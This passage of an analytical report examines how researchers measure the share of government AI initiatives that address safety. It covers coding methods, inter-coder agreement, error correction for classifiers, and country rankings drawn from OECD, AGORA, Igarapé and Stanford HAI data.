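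Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs by hand: the British agenda with the Biden order, and the British agenda with the Action Plan. The models' scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points, a large gap on a five-point scale. Switching models changed the average gap with a given expert by 0.43 to 0.70 points, whereas switching experts changed a given model's average gap by only about 0.3.

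Semitsu and colleagues describe agreement among the three experts as high, but the experts gave identical scores in only eight of the 30 comparisons. On security in the Action Plan, they gave 0, 2 and 3. They had also seen the machine-written summaries before scoring, which may have made their scores more similar.

The experts' median scores, averaged across the 15 headings, were 1.7 for the Biden order and 2.6 for the Action Plan. This is also surprising, because it places the plan that was mainly about winning a technological race closer to the British safety agenda. All three experts gave the Biden order 0 on transparency and on inclusive access, possibly because ChatGPT had extracted nothing there to compare. Nobody tested the extraction step, so the study may well understate how much the results depend on the choice of model.

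Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models and having people review the output. They think the models and experts differed partly because the instructions had no worked examples of each score. The study used only Japanese text, and results in other languages could differ. The method measures how similar two documents are, not how much either emphasises safety.

### An instrument for scoring policies

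Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring emphasis in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. Their tool scores a policy from 0 to 100 on each of five topics: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They built it from 91 exemplary policies, nearly all American, and interviews with 24 experts.

Each topic has a list of weighted items, 31 in all. For safety and security, testing counts for 25% of the score. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight count for 15% each, and whistleblower protection, independent audits and physical safety count for 10% each. None of these seven items is about alignment or loss of control, so the tool measures safety in roughly the middle sense, and a law devoted entirely to preventing loss of control could get a mediocre score.

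The weights are partly a matter of judgement. Carvão and colleagues ran a topic model on the 20 safety policies in their set and found that cybersecurity and risk testing made up about 30% of the content, and incident response only about 7%. They still gave incident reporting a weight of 15% because the experts thought it important.

To score a policy, the tool cuts it into overlapping chunks of 200 words. It converts each chunk and each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then keeps the best match for each item. This catches a short safety clause in a long bill, but it can give one isolated passage too much influence. The scores measure only what a policy is about, so a clause that exempted companies from testing could score as well as one that required it.

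In the main check, 73 of the 91 policies (80%) scored highest on the topic under which the team had filed them. This figure overstates the tool's accuracy, because the team had used the same policies to develop the items. Most of the mismatches were in the safety group, whose 20 policies scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3).

The same confusion appeared in a larger test on 883 American documents from AGORA. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the tool sorted similar numbers of documents into the other three topics but differed in which they put under safety and which under national security. Carvão and colleagues trace this to cybersecurity, which is on the lists for both topics. They treat the overlap as a real feature of the policies. The simplest response is to let a document count under both topics.

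Commercial models, by contrast, focused too heavily on a document's main subject. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, the tool gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy. A model that does this will tend to miss the safety chapter of a growth strategy, so it is better to ask about safety separately, passage by passage. All these scores come from one plain prompt, which Carvão and colleagues wrote to imitate an ordinary policy analyst, and a more careful prompt might have produced better scores.

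### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Whoever does the coding, a second coder should independently repeat a sample. The percentage agreement between the two coders is misleading when most documents have nothing to do with safety. If 5% of a corpus concerns safety in the narrow sense, a coder who answered "no" every time without reading anything would be right 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 documents.

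| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: safety | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Coder A: not safety | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 documents. If they had handed out their labels at random, in the same proportions, they would both have chosen "safety" for 5% of documents (0.20 × 0.25) and "not safety" for 60% (0.80 × 0.75). Chance alone would therefore produce 65% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

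kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

This level of agreement is "moderate" on the scale in *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026). It is below the minimum of 0.70 set in *Listening to the Workforce* (2026), a study of construction workers' posts about safety, so by that standard the two coders should revise their rule and try again.

Kappa falls when a category is rare. If the coders had agreed on only three safety documents and 82 others, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed 85% of the time, but kappa would have been about 0.21. The estimate also becomes very uncertain. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI risks, two coders reached a kappa of 0.80 on 100 randomly chosen answers. Only 9 to 13 were positive cases, and the 95% interval ran from 0.56 to 0.96. A random sample of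 100 documents is therefore too small to show whether the coders agree on safety in the narrow sense.

Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of the disagreements, which matters most when estimating a share. Coder A found 20% of the documents to be about safety and coder B found 25%. If each coder had instead found seven or eight that the other missed, kappa would have been about the same, but the two shares would have been almost identical.

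### Correcting the share for errors

If a researcher knows how often a classifier errs in each direction, it is possible to correct the share without finding the individual mistakes. Two rates are necessary. Sensitivity is the proportion of real safety documents that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of other documents that it wrongly labels as safety. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, by writing the observed share as the sum of correct and false detections:

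observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a classifier flags 20% of documents as being about safety, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the true share is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%. In a corpus of 800 documents, 100 would be about safety, and the classifier would catch 90 of them. It would also wrongly flag 70 of the other 700. Nearly half of the 160 flagged documents would be mistakes, even though the classifier labels 90% of all documents correctly.

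False positives distort the estimated share most when the true share is small, because more documents can be wrongly counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme example in which one item in 1,000 is a real case and a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. The uncorrected share for the narrow sense, which fewer documents meet, is therefore more likely to be too high than the share for the wide sense.

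The correction needs error rates from documents that people have coded by hand, and these rates are uncertain too. Suppose a classifier reports that 5% of initiatives concern narrow-sense safety, that its sensitivity is 90%, and that it wrongly flags three of 100 hand-coded documents on other subjects. The best estimate of the true share is then 2.3%. But three errors in 100 are compatible with a real false-positive rate from about 1% to 8%. At 1% the true share would be 4.5%, and at 8% the formula gives a negative number. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that this uncertainty overwhelms the estimate when cases are very rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier barely separates the two classes, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero. In both situations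 it is better for people to read every document the classifier flags, plus a sample of the rest.

The hand-coded sample must also represent the corpus. Selecting documents that look relevant helps test agreement on a rare category, but these documents are harder to classify than average, so the error rates will be wrong unless the researcher reweights them. Comparisons between countries also need separate error rates for each language. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of English documents and 10% of German ones because *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security, applying a single correction to both will overstate Germany's emphasis on safety relative to that of English-speaking countries.

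Some documents have no right classification, although the discussion so far has assumed that they all do. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the share twice, first counting all the ambiguous documents as "not safety" and then counting them all as "safety". If 12 of a country's 100 documents clearly concern safety and eight could go either way, its share is between 12% and 20%. Another country with a range of 15% to 18% could have a higher or lower share, and coding the documents more carefully under the same rule will not determine which.

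## What share of initiatives addresses safety

Nobody appears to have published the share of all government AI initiatives worldwide that address safety. The available figures cover smaller sets of documents or countries, and they range from 1.5% to 92%. Nearly every national AI strategy endorses ethical AI, which is safety in the wide sense. About half of American federal documents on AI mention the security of AI systems, which belongs to the middle sense. Fewer than one in four of these documents mention misaligned systems or dangerous capabilities, which make up most of the narrow sense, and about one in 15 sets out detailed measures against either.

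### The missing OECD figure

In January 2024, the OECD's database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to a report to its governing council on how countries were applying the OECD AI Principles (OECD, 2024). More than 300 of them (at least 29%) related to the principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, but the report gives no such count for the principle on robustness, security and safety. It lists growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, research, and skills as the focus of most national strategies. Safety is not on that list, but its omission from a summary is only weak evidence that most strategies don't focus on it.

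A count for the safety principle would also be hard to interpret, because a country could do well on it by legislating only for self-driving cars. According to an OECD summary from 2023, when the database had just over 930 initiatives, governments had acted on this principle mainly through traffic law. The examples in the 2024 report include laws on self-driving cars in six countries, a Canadian rule that federal bodies must assess the impact of automated decision systems before launching them, and a Turkish plan for a national inventory of data. The first two concern safety in the middle sense, and the third arguably doesn't concern safety.

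The only safety shares for the OECD record therefore come from Susan Ariel Aaronson's 2022 audit, which gives 5% counting by title and 22% counting by theme, both for the wide sense of safety. Counting by principle would give a higher share, because by January 2024 just one of the five values-based principles covered at least 29% of entries. But many of those entries have little to do with safety in any sense, such as a French scheme to help small firms adopt AI and a Portuguese project that uses AI against illegal fishing.

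### The wide sense: nearly every national strategy

The figure is much higher for national strategies. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 of them in English, developed a list of codes from the patterns they found, and then reread every strategy to mark each code as present or absent. Ethical use of AI was present in 68 strategies (92%), second only to support for national AI research, which was in 71 (96%). Building national capacity appeared in 61 and becoming a leader in AI in 59. The goals included human rights in 23 strategies (31%) and national security in 15 (20%).

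The 92% figure counts any strategy that mentions "ethical AI use", a broad heading with ten specific codes under it, including privacy, transparency and human dignity. A strategy could presumably qualify just by promising to protect personal data. More demanding commitments were rarer, with fewer than 30 strategies concentrating on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language but do little about it.

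Including the missing strategies could lower the share that endorses ethical AI, but it would still be a majority. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 countries with a strategy, but they could not obtain ten countries' documents and left out those in other languages. They report leaving out 11 because of language, but their list of countries marks 20. If 20 is correct, they left at least 30 strategies unread. If none of those 30 endorsed ethical AI, the share would be 68 of 104, or 65%. If all of them did, it would be 94%.

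The 74 documents include both revised strategies and the ones they replaced, so a country can be counted more than once. Governments published 51 of them in 2022 or earlier, before the Bletchley summit, including 18 in 2019, the most of any year.

Three of the codes in Faveri and Bhasin's list mention safety: "ensure safety and security" (under human-centred AI), "safe and responsible AI" (under ethical use) and "addresses safety and ethical risks" (under regulation). Each combines safety with something else, so a total for any of them would measure safety in the middle or wide sense, and the written results give no such totals. No code covers alignment, loss of control or dangerous capabilities. The study therefore cannot provide a narrow-sense share of national strategies, and no other published count seems to provide one.

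The lack of a code for losing control of AI is weak evidence that few strategies discuss it. Faveri and Bhasin based their codes on what they saw in the strategies, including innovation competitions and use of the media. If many governments had written about losing control of AI, there would probably be a code for it. But they may have filed such passages under "safety and ethical risks", and the age of the strategies makes the subject less likely to come up. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future coders add safety frameworks to the list of codes.

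Regional studies also group safety with other concerns. The "Safety" column in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), which compares African national strategies, rates the prominence of ethical, governance and risk-management concerns together. The paper finds that attention to safety is uneven and mostly about near-term risks.

### How MIT and CSET mapped a thousand documents

CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, produced the best figures for the middle and narrow senses by using a language model to classify the legal texts in AGORA. Their pilot, published in October 2025, covered more than 950 documents, and the April 2026 update covered more than 1,000. The model rated each document's coverage of 24 risks on the three-point scale from no mention to detailed measures.

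In the trial on six American documents, the team compared the models' cost and their agreement with the human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, so the team used it to classify the rest. Six documents may be enough to reject a bad model, but they are too few to show much about rare categories. By the model's count, about one in 18 American federal documents mentions AI pursuing its own goals, so six picked at random would have only a 29% chance of including at least one. In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation study and relied on spot checks in the meantime.

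Across the whole collection, the most covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Governance failure probably does not belong on this list, because the model misapplied the category. The least covered risks are the welfare and rights of AI systems, interactions between many AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities are on neither list.

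The MIT team suggests that this order may reflect how mature each topic is and how easily it fits an established regulatory concept. That seems plausible, because privacy and cybersecurity had laws and regulators long before modern AI, while no agency had the job of preventing an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal.

The collection is still mostly American, and most of its documents are proposals. Since Congress passes only a small fraction of the bills its members introduce, the results show what American lawmakers proposed more than what they enacted. The model also tended to record coverage that was not there when a document contained general language about governance. The MIT team asks readers to treat the scores as broad patterns rather than precise measurements.

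### The middle sense: about half of American documents

The counts from Hung and colleagues cover the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Two of the risks belong to the middle sense. Security weaknesses appear in 332 documents, and a lack of capability or robustness appears in 261. No count has been published of the documents that mention at least one of them. The number must be between 332, if every document in the smaller group is also in the larger, and 593, if the groups don't overlap, so the middle-sense share is between 48.5% and 86.7%. For detailed measures, the same reasoning gives a range of 10.7% to 21.1%.

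AGORA excludes older, general laws, which contain much of the law on whether machines work safely. For example, only 93 of the 684 documents mention finance or insurance, although general laws regulate American banks heavily and would apply to many of their uses of AI. The omission matters less for the narrow sense of safety, because few older laws cover systems that evade human control.

Outside the United States, the nearest equivalent is a share of countries rather than initiatives. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) uses the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries with a category for "safety, accuracy and reliability". Of the 41 African countries surveyed, 11 (27%) showed any activity in that category. The index includes work by companies, universities and charities as well as governments, so the share of African governments that had acted may be lower.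 Only Kenya had all three kinds of evidence that the index covers: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government.

### The narrow sense: common enough to find, rarely in detail

Two of the 24 risks closely match the narrow sense of safety. The first is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which includes goal misgeneralisation and systems that seek power or copy themselves. The second is AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with developing weapons. The first appears in 38 documents (5.6%) and the second in 123 (18.0%), so between 18.0% and 23.5% mention at least one, depending on how many mention both. The share is probably near the lower end, because the definition of the first risk refers to misaligned systems using dangerous capabilities, so documents that mention one risk will often mention the other.

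Detailed measures are much rarer. Between 5.8% and 7.3% of the documents include them for at least one of the two risks, and 1.5% include them for misaligned goals.

Misaligned goals rank joint 17th of the 24 risks by number of mentions, level with environmental harm and exposure to toxic content. Of the 38 documents that mention each risk, 17 have detailed measures on toxic content, ten on misaligned goals and two on environmental harm. Few American lawmakers mention misalignment compared with robustness or security, but those who do go into detail about as often (26%, against 27% for robustness and 22% for security).

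The risk from interactions between AI agents gets even less attention. Nine documents mention it and one has detailed measures, although experts the MIT group surveyed in late 2025 judged several sectors highly vulnerable to it. None of the 684 documents mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems.

The count for misaligned goals is small, so even a modest error rate would change it greatly. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of the documents that don't cover this risk, about 20 of the 38 it counted would be mistakes. The model is also known to overestimate coverage, so 5.6% is more likely to be too high than too low.

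It is safer to keep the narrow sense as it is than to add the category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which 112 documents mention. Hung and colleagues' appendix swaps the definitions of this category and the one for fraud and scams. This may only be a layout error, but if the model was given the same text, the two counts may also be swapped or mixed together.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses what 24 countries have in place for AI safety, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. Researchers at Renmin University and Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Most countries did relatively well on having institutions but poorly on technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven of the 24) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and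 near misses, or for limiting AI systems' permissions.

That figure covers only the most capable AI systems, but a wide range of harms. The assessment sorts risks into five groups, which include fraud, misinformation and effects on jobs, and loss of control is one item in the last group. A country could therefore have a good system for reporting incidents and use it only for scams.

A much smaller exercise also suggests that detail is scarce. The essay *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores 21 instruments on 29 risks from 0 to 3, and the average is 0.64, between no mention and a bare reference. Companies' own policies covered risks from frontier models best, so a score for governments alone would presumably be lower on those risks.

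The share of all government initiatives that address safety in the narrow sense seems most likely to be in the low single digits, but this is a rough guess because none of these sources measures it directly. The OECD's database includes chatbots and scholarships, which deal with risk less often than laws and regulations do, so its share is probably lower than the 6% or 7% of American documents with detailed measures. AGORA tends to miss safety institutes that have no legal basis, and counting them would raise the share, but there are few of them, and one percentage point of the OECD's database in mid-2026 was 23 initiatives. A random sample of 400 entries would give a much better estimate. If 12 of them (3%) met the narrow definition, the true share would probably be between about 2% and 5%.

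### Why the shares differ so much

| Source | Corpus | Sense of safety | Share | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national strategies in English, 2017–2025 | Wide (ethical use) | 92% | 2026 |
| Aaronson's audit | 780 entries in the OECD record, August 2022 | Wide | 5% by title, 22% by theme | 2023 |
| Hung and colleagues | 684 US federal documents, 2020 to January 2026 | Middle (security or robustness) | 49–87% mention it, 11–21% in detail | 2026 |
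| *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* | 41 African countries | Middle | 27% show any activity | 2025 |
| Hung and colleagues | The same 684 documents | Narrow (misaligned goals or dangerous capabilities) | 18–24% mention it, 6–7% in detail | 2026 |
| Hung and colleagues | The same 684 documents | Alignment only | 5.6% mention it, 1.5% in detail | 2026 |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries, August 2026 | Advanced AI only, but all harms | Under 30% have stable incident reporting | 2026 |

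The share of American documents that address safety depends more on which risk is counted than on how much detail is required. Nearly nine times as many documents address security weaknesses (332) as misaligned goals (38). The 38 that address misaligned goals are about four times as many as the ten that also include detailed measures.

The choice of corpus affects the share about as much. In the wide sense of safety, 92% of national strategies address it, compared with 5% or 22% of entries in the OECD record. A long strategy has more room for a mention of ethics than an OECD entry, which often describes one research grant or one piece of software.

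National security is a goal in 20% of the national strategies but comes up in 415 of the 684 American documents (61%), though few would accuse the American government or others of neglecting it. Part of the gap may be real. But AGORA splits the annual defence acts into many separate documents, whereas other governments may keep their military plans for AI out of their national strategies. The coding also differs, since a strategy had to make national security a goal, while an American document only had to mention it as a sector.

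Counting documents equally also distorts the share. In the American corpus, a presidential order on AI counts as much as a section of a flood-forecasting bill that offers research fellowships and mentions machine learning as a possible topic. A share weighted by money or legal force might be quite different, but none exists.

### Which comparisons hold

The safest comparisons are between rows of the same study. American federal documents mention security weaknesses nine times as often as misaligned goals, a gap too large for any plausible error rate to reverse. Misaligned goals and environmental harm are tied, but a few misclassified documents could put either one ahead.

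National strategies likewise endorse ethical AI far more often than they make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin coded human rights as a principle separately, so the 23 strategies are only those that treat rights as something to achieve. Others may promise to respect rights while pursuing other goals.

The 92% figure for ethics covers strategies from many countries, while the 5.6% figure for alignment mostly covers bills from one, so comparing them doesn't show that governments care 16 times as much about ethics as about alignment. The 22% in the OECD record and the 6% or 7% in the American documents differ in corpus, definition of safety and threshold as well as date, so they don't show that interest in safety declined between 2022 and 2026.

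Trends are hard to establish even within one study. Faveri and Bhasin decided against yearly percentages because the numbers are so small. With only three strategies from 2017 and five from 2025, a few documents could move a code from 0% to 100%. The number of strategies in their study also peaks in 2019, which makes almost any theme appear to peak then too.

These shares can't be used to rank countries by their emphasis on safety. No other country has figures based on the same documents and scale as the American ones, and the published totals for national strategies combine all the countries. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries by one method, but it warns against reading the results as a ranking.

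## Which countries have the most safety initiatives

The United States probably has the most AI safety initiatives, and the United Kingdom may come second. The order below them depends on the measure. There appears to be no published country-by-country count of government initiatives that concern only safety. The closest is a ranking in *Governance Gaps* (2025), a study of regional disparities by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. It lists the United States (131), the United Kingdom (50), Germany (33), France (28), China (27) and Australia (26) as having the most initiatives "emphasizing safety and alignment", but these figures count everything the institute recorded about each country, whether or not it concerned safety.

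### What the Igarapé database counts

The database holds 734 initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations, up to the end of 2024. The institute sorts them into seven types, from laws and national strategies to reports and voluntary commitments, and notes which of five principles each one addresses. It describes the collection as policies on safety and alignment, but about 47% of the entries came from the OECD's record, from which the institute kept policies with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, and these could include a grant scheme for AI start-ups.

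Only 391 of the 734 entries (53%) address the principle of "safety, security, and robustness", which is roughly safety in the middle sense. Almost as many (364) promote an "AI innovation ecosystem", and an entry can do both. The study does not break down the 391 by country, so its ranking of countries by safety initiatives is the same as its ranking by all AI initiatives. It therefore cannot show whether the countries with the most AI policy also have the most safety policy.

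The United States would keep its lead under most ways of selecting only the entries that concern safety. Even if all 50 British entries did, the United Kingdom would overtake it only if fewer than 50 of the 131 American entries (38%) did. The order of the lower-ranked countries could change much more easily. If half of Germany's 33 entries and three-quarters of Singapore's 24 concerned safety, Singapore would be ahead by 18 to about 17.

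The totals also include initiatives from bodies other than governments. Governments produced 496 of the initiatives (68%), companies and their associations 78, intergovernmental bodies 63, non-profit groups 51, and universities and research institutes 46. In the Global North, the richer regions, the government share is 63%. If the same share of the 131 American initiatives came from government, and 53% of those concerned safety, about 44 would be government safety initiatives.

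The United States has a smaller lead, or none, in a separate count of all AI initiatives. *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD*, a chart from Susan Ariel Aaronson's 2022 audit, shows 58 for the European Union and 55 for the United States. The American figure was about 7% of the 814 entries then in the OECD record, compared with 18% of the Igarapé database. The two years between the counts may explain some of the difference, and Igarapé's addition of guidelines from companies and research groups, many of them presumably American, probably explains some too.

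### Who produces AI policy

The Igarapé Institute counts 299 safety initiatives in Europe and Central Asia, 147 in North America, 129 in East Asia and the Pacific, 45 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 35 in the Middle East and North Africa, 26 in South Asia (25 of them in India) and 15 in sub-Saharan Africa. The number grew fastest in sub-Saharan Africa, from three in 2015–2019 to 12 in 2020–2024. It grew by only 19% in Europe and Central Asia, but that was 26 more initiatives, compared with nine more in sub-Saharan Africa, so the gap between the two regions widened.

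The study also finds that governments account for 92% of AI policy initiatives in the Global South and companies for 3%, compared with 63% and 13% in the Global North. Part of this difference comes from the institute's sources. The OECD record, which mostly leaves out companies and charities, supplied 58% of the southern entries and 48% of the northern ones. An inventory of ethics guidelines by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch supplied 6% of the southern entries and 22% of the northern ones. The institute acknowledges the bias but considers the contrast clear anyway, which seems fair for a difference this large.

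One of its tables is wrong, presumably because the labels for two income groups were swapped. It lists 105 initiatives for low-income countries and three for upper-middle-income countries, but China, an upper-middle-income country, has 27.

Countries with more technical and administrative capacity publish more AI policy of every kind. The 15 countries that the International Monetary Fund rates best prepared for AI account for 46% of the initiatives according to one passage of the study and 53% according to another. Either way, a country may rank high mostly because it has a large and well-staffed government.

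### Counting laws

Stanford HAI counts the AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. The United Kingdom passed 6, Germany 5 and China 1.

This count is clearer than Igarapé's because a law has either passed or not, but it includes laws on any AI subject. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI research and use. The American Take It Down Act, also from 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, which is safety only in the wide sense. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and that a large law with several AI provisions counts only once.

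The count also favours countries that regulate AI through legislation. Chinese regulators issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023 and on labelling AI-generated content in 2025, but the list includes only one Chinese law. The list has no entry for the European Union, so the EU's AI Act presumably doesn't count towards the totals for France or Italy.

American states are counted separately, and their total is much larger. They passed 150 AI laws in 2025 alone, and California has passed 62 since 2016. One of California's laws, SB 53, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, so it is much closer to the narrow sense than the Take It Down Act is. But the state total also includes laws that limit regulation, such as Montana's Right to Compute Act, which protects people's use of computing for AI from undue government restriction.

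### A score instead of a count

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) scored 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. "Trust and Safety" is one of its five dimensions. Government policies and programmes make up 60% of the Trust and Safety score and cover four subjects: safety and security, redress for people harmed, impact assessments, and AI-enabled misinformation and violence. Civil society work makes up 10%, and background conditions such as cybersecurity and consumer protection make up 30%. Binding rules score higher than voluntary ones, so one strong law can outweigh several weak programmes.

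The resulting ranking is very different from Igarapé's. The Netherlands comes first with 83.67 out of 100, followed by Italy, Bulgaria and Germany. The United States is 34th with 59.21, just behind Chile and Pakistan.

| Country | Igarapé entries, to 2024 | AI laws, 2016–2025 | Trust and Safety rank | Overall rank in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 131 | 25 | 34 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 6 | 24 | 7 |
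| Germany | 33 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| France | 28 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| China | 27 | 1 | 26 | 42 |
| Australia | 26 | 2 | 23 | 23 |
| India | 25 | 1 | 36 | 46 |
| Singapore | 24 | Not in the G20 | 37 | 40 |
| Italy | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | Outside the top six | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Japan | Outside the top six | 10 | 28 | 24 |
| Netherlands | Outside the top six | Not in the G20 | 1 | 5 |

EU members take 20 of the top 22 places for Trust and Safety, and Norway and Switzerland take the other two. This is largely because Adams and colleagues credited the AI Act and two other EU laws to every member state, and these laws cover all four policy subjects. They account for much of Bulgaria's third place. Romania, the lowest-placed EU member, ranks above Australia and the United Kingdom.

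The last two columns are the best available comparison between safety and AI policy in general. They are broadly similar, with some large exceptions such as the United Kingdom and China. China's difference is partly due to a penalty of up to 10% for government uses of AI that threaten human rights, which lowers the overall score but not the scores for each dimension.

Comparing a country's Trust and Safety score with its own average across the five dimensions avoids this problem, and works a little like a share of its total score. China scores about 16 points above its own average on Trust and Safety and South Korea about 14, compared with four for the average country. The United States is only two points above its average, and the United Kingdom is six below, even though it opened the first AI safety institute. This is probably because the index gives a lot of weight to broad legal protection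 and little to testing frontier models.

### What inflates a count

More thorough reporting raises a country's total even if the country has no extra policies. In August 2022, for example, only Chile had listed its membership of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact, in the OECD record, so the pact raised only Chile's count, by one. The British government listed nine separate items on data governance, including a meetup on natural language processing.

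Federal countries have more governments that can launch initiatives. The American page of *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* includes a North Carolina programme that helps state agencies try out AI products. It also includes the Stargate Project, a data-centre venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Neither is a federal policy or about safety. Counting state and private initiatives separately solves most of this problem, but the European Union is harder to deal with. Its AI Act can be counted once for the EU or once for every member, and the choice can move a country like Bulgaria from the middle of a table to near the top.

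Splitting one programme into several entries has a similar effect. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, from Aaronson's audit, found that Argentina's national AI plan, Germany's research centres and Australia's technology roadmap each appeared twice. The OECD's data also listed parts of some policies on separate rows, which Igarapé merged. A single split hardly affects a total of 131, but a country's safety count would triple if its only safety initiative were an institute whose research fund and testing programme had their own entries.

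English-language searches favour countries whose governments publish in English. Igarapé filled gaps by searching for terms such as "[Country name] AI policy" and also used American podcasts to find recent developments. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and Singapore together have 256 of its 734 entries (35%). They might well have had many entries anyway, but an English search is less likely to find a small programme in Austria, Chile or Greece, whose national strategies Faveri and Bhasin list as available only in German, Spanish and Greek.

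### When count and share disagree

Suppose country A has 80 AI initiatives, 12 of which concern safety, while country B has eight, three of which do. Country A has more safety initiatives, but they make up 15% of its total, compared with 37.5% of country B's.

B's share rests on so few initiatives that it could easily be a fluke. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying shares that would be reasonably compatible with each result. The Wilson formula works well for small numbers:

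interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of initiatives and z is 1.96. The interval is about 9% to 24% for A and about 14% to 69% for B. These intervals overlap, so both governments could have the same underlying share, such as 20%.

Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. A more direct test assumes that the 15 safety initiatives are distributed at random among all 88. B's eight would then include three or more about 13% of the time, so the evidence that B emphasises safety more is weak.

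| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety initiatives | 12 of 80 | 3 of 8 |
| Share (95% interval) | 15% (9–24%) | 37.5% (14–69%) |
| Share if one safety entry is a mistake | 14% | 25% |
| Share if officials forgot two chatbots | 15% | 30% |

The intervals account only for chance, and they are calculated as if the recorded initiatives were a random sample of what a government does, which isn't the case. If A's record includes 40 AI tools for public services and the researcher removes them, A's share doubles to 30%, well outside its original interval.

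The number of safety initiatives is the better measure of how much safety work a country has under way, and large countries will usually have the most. To compare emphasis, it is better to use the share of a country's AI initiatives that address safety, but only for countries with enough initiatives to make that share stable. A ranking by share should also show the number of initiatives behind each percentage, because countries with very few initiatives will fill both the top and the bottom of the table.

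### Which countries stay near the top

France has the most consistent record. It is fourth in the Igarapé ranking, joint third for AI laws and eighth for Trust and Safety. Germany is third in the Igarapé ranking, seventh for AI laws and fourth for Trust and Safety. The AI Act raises both countries' scores in the index but not in the Igarapé count, which lists the Act under the EU.

The United States has the most entries in the Igarapé database and the most laws, but it is 34th on the index, so its lead depends on measuring volume. The United Kingdom is second for entries, sixth for laws and 24th on the index. Italy ranks high for laws and on the index but has only nine database entries.

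Other countries are near the top on only one measure: South Korea and Japan for laws, China and Australia in the Igarapé ranking, and the Netherlands and Bulgaria on the index. China's position depends the most on method, because it is counted as having one law, and that total would rise if regulators' binding rules were included.

None of these measures covers only safety in the narrow sense. AI safety institutes are better evidence of work on it, but there are too few of them to rank countries by. One of Igarapé's sources, an October 2024 analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covered institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. Of these, only the United States, the United Kingdom and France are among Igarapé's top six countries. Canada has at most 16 entries in the Igarapé database, has one AI law and ranks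 41st for Trust and Safety, so anyone using those measures to find governments working on advanced AI would probably overlook it.

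## Whether safety is framed differently from AI strategy in general

Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 presents danger from AI mainly as something that slows adoption of the technology, while documents from the government's AI safety institute present it as something to understand and prevent. Both often use words like "safe", "trust" and "responsible", so a keyword count might find little difference between them. They differ in framing, which is how a document selects and presents a problem, its causes and its remedies.

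No published study appears to compare safety documents with general AI strategies across many countries. Researchers have measured how the strategies are framed on their own, which shows what other priorities compete with safety for a government's attention. Finding out whether governments write differently when safety is the only subject still requires reading pairs of documents closely. The Canadian pair suggests that they do, although part of the difference comes from the type of document.

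### The four parts of a frame

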